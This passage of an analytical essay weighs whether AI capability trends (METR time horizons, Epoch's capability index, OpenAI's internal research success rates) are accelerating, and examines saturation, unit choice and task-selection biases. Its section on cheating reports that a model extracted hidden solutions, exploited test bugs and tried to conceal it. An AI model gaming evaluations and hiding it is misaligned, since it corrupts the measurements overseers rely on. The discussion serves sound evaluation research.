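Counting from 2019, the trend was seven years old in 2026, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. This is an argument against expecting a plateau now, and equally against expecting an upward bend, since either would end a straight-line trend. But if the current line started with the change of pace in 2024, it was only about two years old in 2026, and the chance that it ends within another two is 50%.

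### Results since early 2026

Epoch's ECI has kept rising in nearly a straight line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, an increase of about 18 points a year. Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview, which would mean about 17 points a year since GPT-5. On a double exponential whose doubling time halves every two years, its score would have been about 166.

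This is some evidence against a strong continuing bend, but it depends on a converted score. Epoch had not published its own result for Mythos Preview, so the outside estimate rescales the model's score on Anthropic's index. Todd had heard that 161 was probably slightly too high, and a lower score would fit an upward bend even less well. His best guess is that Mythos Preview looks ordinary on Epoch's index and exceptional on Anthropic's because Anthropic's contains more long coding tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the top end. He gives more weight to Anthropic's index because coding matters more for AI that speeds up AI research.

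Todd also named a result that would support an acceleration. If Mythos Preview was as far ahead as Anthropic's index suggested, its 80% horizon should be about six hours, which he counted as six months of progress in two. Malo and colleagues list an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, about half that, for the model with the 17.4-hour horizon. They give only its release month, April 2026, but it is almost certainly Mythos Preview. Its 80% horizon is still three times the one hour that Todd gives for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. One of those two measurements may be off, so the result doesn't settle much.

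People also disagree about whether AI is keeping up with AI 2027, whose published graph was nearly a double exponential. Mowshowitz writes that the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam concludes the opposite from the slow growth of the 80% horizon in OpenAI's research. Mowshowitz compares the scenario with how fast a company improves its models on tasks that are easy to check, while Naam compares it with how long a task the models can reliably finish in everyday research.

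OpenAI's reported success rates for its agents suggest another reason the real-world trend can look slow. A logistic curve fitted to their success rates on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks gives a 50% horizon that has grown from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours, while the 80% horizon has grown only from about 13 minutes to 16. With only two points per curve, the 80% figures are very rough, and the mix of tasks may have changed. But if the pattern is real, most of the improvement was on tasks the agents still often fail, so it barely shows in the 80% horizon.

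## What limits any curve fitted to benchmark scores?

A curve fitted to benchmark scores can be wrong about how capable AI is, how fast it is improving, or whether the improvement is speeding up. Most of the known faults in METR's time horizons make AI look more or less capable than it is without changing the trend much, which shifts forecast dates by months or a couple of years. The faults that could make progress falsely appear to accelerate, or hide a real acceleration, mostly concern the longest tasks, and METR's suite had few such tasks until November 2026.

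Suppose a model's measured horizon differs from its true horizon by $e$ doublings:

$$\log_2 H_{\text{measured}} = \log_2 H_{\text{true}} + e$$

If $e$ is the same for every model, the whole line shifts up or down without changing shape. For example, if all the human times are twice too long, $e = 1$, and every milestone on a single exponential appears to arrive one doubling time too early. If $e$ grows steadily over the years, the line is too steep and the doubling time comes out too short. If $e$ is near zero for older models and grows only among the newest, a straight line seems to bend upward.

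### Scores that can't pass 100%

Percentage scores distort the curvature most obviously. The table shows two imaginary series of models on a test with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, using the same S-shaped curve as the ECI. One series gains one unit of ability every year. The other gains one unit a year until year 4 and two units a year after that.

| Year | Steady ability | Score | Ability that speeds up | Score |
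|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | −3 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | −2 | 11.9% |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | −1 | 26.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1% | 2 | 88.1% |
| 6 | 2 | 88.1% | 4 | 98.2% |
| 7 | 3 | 95.3% | 6 | 99.8% |

The steady series gains 3 points in the first year, 23 in the fourth and only 7 in the seventh, although its ability grows at a constant pace. The first four years alone would look like an acceleration, and the last three alone would look like a plateau. In the other series, ability does accelerate, but the score levels off sooner. It gains 10 points between years 5 and 6, while the steady series gains 15.

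A forecaster can convert the scores back into abilities, but the conversion becomes unreliable near 100%. In the steady series, going from 50% to 51% takes about two weeks, while going from 98% to 99% takes more than eight months. A few lucky answers at that level can therefore look like most of a year's progress.

Errors in the test lower the ceiling further. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 is 0.81 units of ability if a forecaster assumes a ceiling of 93.5%, but only 0.37 units with a ceiling of 100%, so assuming 100% understates the progress by more than half.

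The conversions behind METR's and Epoch AI's scales only work while the tests still contain tasks that the best models fail.

### Points, hours or dollars

The same progress can be a straight line in one unit and an exponential in another. Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points go with one doubling of the 80% horizon, according to Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. If a model gains $\Delta E$ points on the index, its 80% horizon should therefore grow from $H_0$ to

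$$H = H_0 \cdot 2^{\Delta E/5}$$

By Naam's rule, a gain of 15 points a year means three doublings, or eightfold growth. Epoch AI estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. These rates correspond to doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months.

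Another change of unit turns a single exponential into a double one. Suppose every hour of a task involves one decision between two options, and someone measures difficulty by the number of possible sequences of decisions, $N$. A task of $H$ hours then has $N = 2^H$ sequences. If the horizon doubles every four months, both measures grow as follows:

| Month | Horizon in hours | Possible sequences |
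|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 | 8 | 256 |
| 16 | 16 | 65,536 |

The horizon grows exponentially and is proportional to the logarithm of $N$, so $N$ grows double exponentially. The models rank in the same order in both units, and the progress is the same, but a different forecast seems natural in each. If $N$ doubles at a steady rate, the horizon gains the same number of hours every month, which is far slower growth than if the horizon itself doubles at a steady rate.

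In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that claims about exponential progress need an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. He thinks AI capability has no such scale. A higher benchmark score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but it may not show how much better. In that case, Lewis says, benchmarks can't show whether progress is accelerating or stalling. For some goals, such as scientific breakthroughs, any success would be transformative, and a higher success rate after that would matter much less.

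Human task time avoids part of this objection. An hour of work is a real quantity, and forecasters already state their thresholds in hours or months of work, so hours are a natural unit for asking when AI could take over a given amount of labour. But using hours gives no reason to expect that all doublings of human time are equally hard for AI, and Fithian's estimates suggest that they are not. Steady doubling is an observed pattern, and a different choice of tasks might not produce it.

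Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI. On the SWE-Lancer benchmark, OpenAI compared AI success with the price of software engineering jobs. The price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs, but it did not correlate with the models' success rate. A METR researcher who wrote about this said he still didn't know why.

METR has also tried measuring capability in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this measure, the expenditure horizon, as the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed costs people about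 $2,500, including what they spend on the many ideas that fail.

METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up a program that was already very fast. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, although METR had estimated its time horizon at over three hours. An exponential curve never reaches zero, so none can pass through a horizon of $0. On this measure, the newest models have gone from useless to slightly useful, and nobody can yet calculate a doubling time.

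### Too few long tasks

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The hardest take about 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already describes the suite as nearly saturated.

METR can no longer put a good upper limit on a model's time horizon once the model solves some of the hardest tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might change the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to eight or 20 hours. With a doubling time of four months, that would move forecast dates about three and a half months later or two months earlier. Errors like this affect the curvature most, because they change the estimates for the newest models but not the older ones.

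METR's current estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is 12 hours, revised after METR found a mistake in its statistical model. The correction, made in March 2026, lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and made the end of the trend slightly less steep. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress at the recent pace.

The human times for long tasks are uncertain too. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of them are estimates, so a consistent error could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Suppose the true horizon doubles every four months, and METR times one-hour tasks correctly but estimates that eight-hour tasks take 16 hours. In one year, the true horizon grows from one hour to eight, but the measured horizon grows from one to 16. The doubling time seems to fall from four months to three, although the models improved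 at a steady pace. If METR instead underestimated how long the long tasks take, it could miss a real acceleration.

The same mistake affects the long-run slope much less than it affects any bend in the last year or two. METR notes that its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so a twofold error at the top changes the average doubling time by less than a tenth.

METR averages the times people took on a task with the geometric mean. The ordinary mean would be about 25% higher, which would mostly change the level of the fitted curve. METR also leaves out failed attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Counting an eight-hour failure as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours would raise the measured task lengths. The lengths of long tasks would probably rise most, because people fail at them more often, and recent progress would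 then look faster.

The choice of tasks may have the opposite effect. METR mostly designs tasks that current models can't do but might be able to do in one or two years. If its staff guess well, the long tasks in the suite are easier for AI than other work of the same length, and the measured horizon rises too fast as models start to complete them.

The choice of tasks also affects the slope. After METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the new doubling time since 2023 fell within the old confidence interval. But METR points out that the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share many, so the change is more significant than its position within the interval suggests.

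### When a model cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon could be from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the attempts in which the model cheated. The lower figure presumably counts them as failures and the higher one as successes. The model extracted hidden solutions, exploited bugs in the test environment and tried to hide what it had done. According to The Decoder, METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of the model's capability.

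The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. On a chart that ends with GPT-5.6 Sol, the line could bend up sharply or flatten depending on the scoring rule. METR judged that the model was not far above the other leading models.

Undetected cheating would be worse for forecasts than detected cheating. If newer models cheat more often and METR misses some of it, measured time horizons grow faster than real ability. If METR counts all detected cheating as failure, it may underestimate a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly.

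Benchmark scores also depend on the software used to run the model. According to the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, much of the practical improvement in AI programming during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools made by Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR doesn't run its tests in either. If the post is right, METR's trend rose too slowly that year. The post also calls for tasks of 16 hours to five days. Long tasks are expensive because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to attempt them. One attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers could take the weeks off work.

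### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in November 2026, but the full title of their report still includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work-week, and the length of task that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes these figures from a report in The Information.

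If time horizons doubled every four months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, they would reach 40 hours in September, which matches the work-week horizon of GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI that month. This fits a single exponential at the recent pace, but it is weak evidence against a bend in the curve, because the two horizons come from different task suites and a work-week is a round figure. If the lengths of the new tasks are again mostly estimates, Cunningham's objection applies to them too.

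On the tasks that require judgment, models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

### Work that the tasks leave out

Tasks that a computer can score, like METR's, are the easiest to use in reinforcement learning. METR says this makes it hard to build a test that doesn't overestimate performance on real work. Its tasks would have to be more realistic than the ones AI companies train on. This may bias the slope, because companies can improve their models faster on work that a computer can check. It may also bias the curvature, because companies greatly expanded this kind of training around 2024, when the trend steepened.

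Time horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. Models' horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for programming, partly because their vision is poor. That gap equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, the computer-use horizon reaches any threshold about two years after the programming horizon. METR also puts the coffee-making horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025, at only about two minutes.

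Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR's original paper lists several ways its tasks are easier than real work. Models don't have to deal with other agents and seldom have to save scarce resources, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. METR also scored the tasks by how messy they are. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

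METR acknowledges this limit. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues found that AI models succeeded less often on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on them. None of the tasks is as messy as a project that lasts months, so the finding may not apply to such projects.

Witkin also suspects that the models' training data included some of the answers. HCAST, a collection of software tasks, supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in the original suite, and about a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of related HCAST tasks that METR used. Eleven of these groups have public solutions, and the tasks in another ten are public. If models memorized the answers, their measured horizons are too long. The slope may also be too steep, because newer models have more recent training data, which is more likely to contain the solutions.

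Witkin's most serious complaint is about METR's measurements of how long humans take to complete the tasks. METR used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task, and found its programmers mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work earned more, although it also offered bonuses for finishing quickly. Witkin considers it unscientific to generalize from so few people.

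METR accepts that its human times are imprecise and that top engineers would be faster, but adding random errors to the times hardly changed its results, because the trend covers such a wide range of task lengths. This is a good reason to trust the slope despite errors in the times. If hourly pay made everyone 50% slower, for example, every horizon would be 50% too long and the doubling time would stay the same. The test is less reassuring about the curvature, which would change if people slowed down more on long tasks than on short ones.

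In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus responds to people alarmed by METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview. He objects that 50% success is a low bar when unreliability is AI's main weakness, and that METR measures software work, not general intelligence. For example, the result is no reason to think that Mythos Preview could watch a two-hour film nobody has seen before and discuss its plot sensibly.

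METR agrees that a 50% success rate is too low for some work. But a stricter standard mainly lowers the horizon rather than changing its growth rate, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same pace over many models. From one model to another, though, the two can grow by very different amounts. On METR's older suite, the 50% horizon more than doubled from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon rose only from 26 minutes to 27, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

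Marcus also argues that much of the recent improvement probably comes from tools such as code interpreters and programs that check answers, which work best in programming and mathematics. He compares extending METR's line to seeing a baby double its weight in four months and expecting the doubling to continue until college. A shortage of chips or energy could end the trend, as could a kind of problem that current methods can't solve. This is a fair warning against any long extrapolation, whether single or double exponential, but it doesn't establish when the trend will end.

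### Research inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish how often their agents succeed at real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted tasks by how long they would take a person and used an AI classifier to judge the results. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and the figures exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

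OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reports how often AI agents completed research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, 35% of attempts to launch them and 25% of attempts to write code to run finished models. The Russian news article on the update gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

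With differences this large, a change in the mix of tasks can create a trend. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were writing code to run models, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring rose to three quarters, the rate would rise to almost 66% even if the agents hadn't improved. A changing mix could also make progress look smaller than it is, since OpenAI says researchers increasingly give agents longer and more demanding tasks.

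Naam uses these data to estimate 80% horizons of about nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. The ECI scores of the companies' models predict horizons of roughly six hours for Google, 41 times his estimate, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his estimate. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates real horizons by a factor of more than 100.

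Part of the gap exists because experts are faster than the people METR timed, up to ten times faster according to Naam. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of three to four, or roughly two doublings. Naam also credits the AI 2027 forecasters with expecting a gap between benchmarks and real work.

Impossible tasks matter so much for the 80% horizon because they use up most of the failures it allows. Suppose a share $f$ of tasks fails however good the AI is, and success on the rest follows METR's logistic curve with a steepness of 1 and a 50% horizon of $h$. Setting the overall success rate to $q$ gives a measured horizon of

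$$H_q = h\left(\frac{1-f}{q} - 1\right)$$

The table applies this to an AI whose true 50% horizon is eight hours.

| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 5% | 7.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 10% | 6.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 15% | 5.6 hours | 30 minutes |
| 20% | 4.8 hours | 0 |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the measured 80% horizon falls to a quarter of its true length, while the 50% horizon falls by less than a third. An 80% horizon of minutes can therefore coexist with a much longer 50% horizon. But if the share of impossible tasks stays the same, both measured horizons still grow at the same rate as the true ones, so impossible tasks can then explain a low horizon but not a gap that keeps widening.

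Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more for forecasts than the gap's current size. If the time horizon on real research stays 33 times shorter than on the benchmark, it follows the same curve about 20 months later, assuming a four-month doubling time. If the gap grows, the horizon on real research doubles more slowly, and dates from METR's trend get less reliable the further ahead they are.

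The evidence for a widening gap depends on the success rate. On the rough curves through OpenAI's two groups of tasks, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months from March to October, only a little slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon grew at a pace that would double it every two years. At OpenAI's own rate of 16.4 index points a year, the 80% horizon should have reached almost 50 minutes instead of 16.

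The 80% figures are very rough, and a larger number of impossible requests or a harder mix of tasks could have lowered them. But if researchers need an agent to be right four times out of five before they stop checking its work, the slow growth at 80% matters more to them than the faster growth at 50%.
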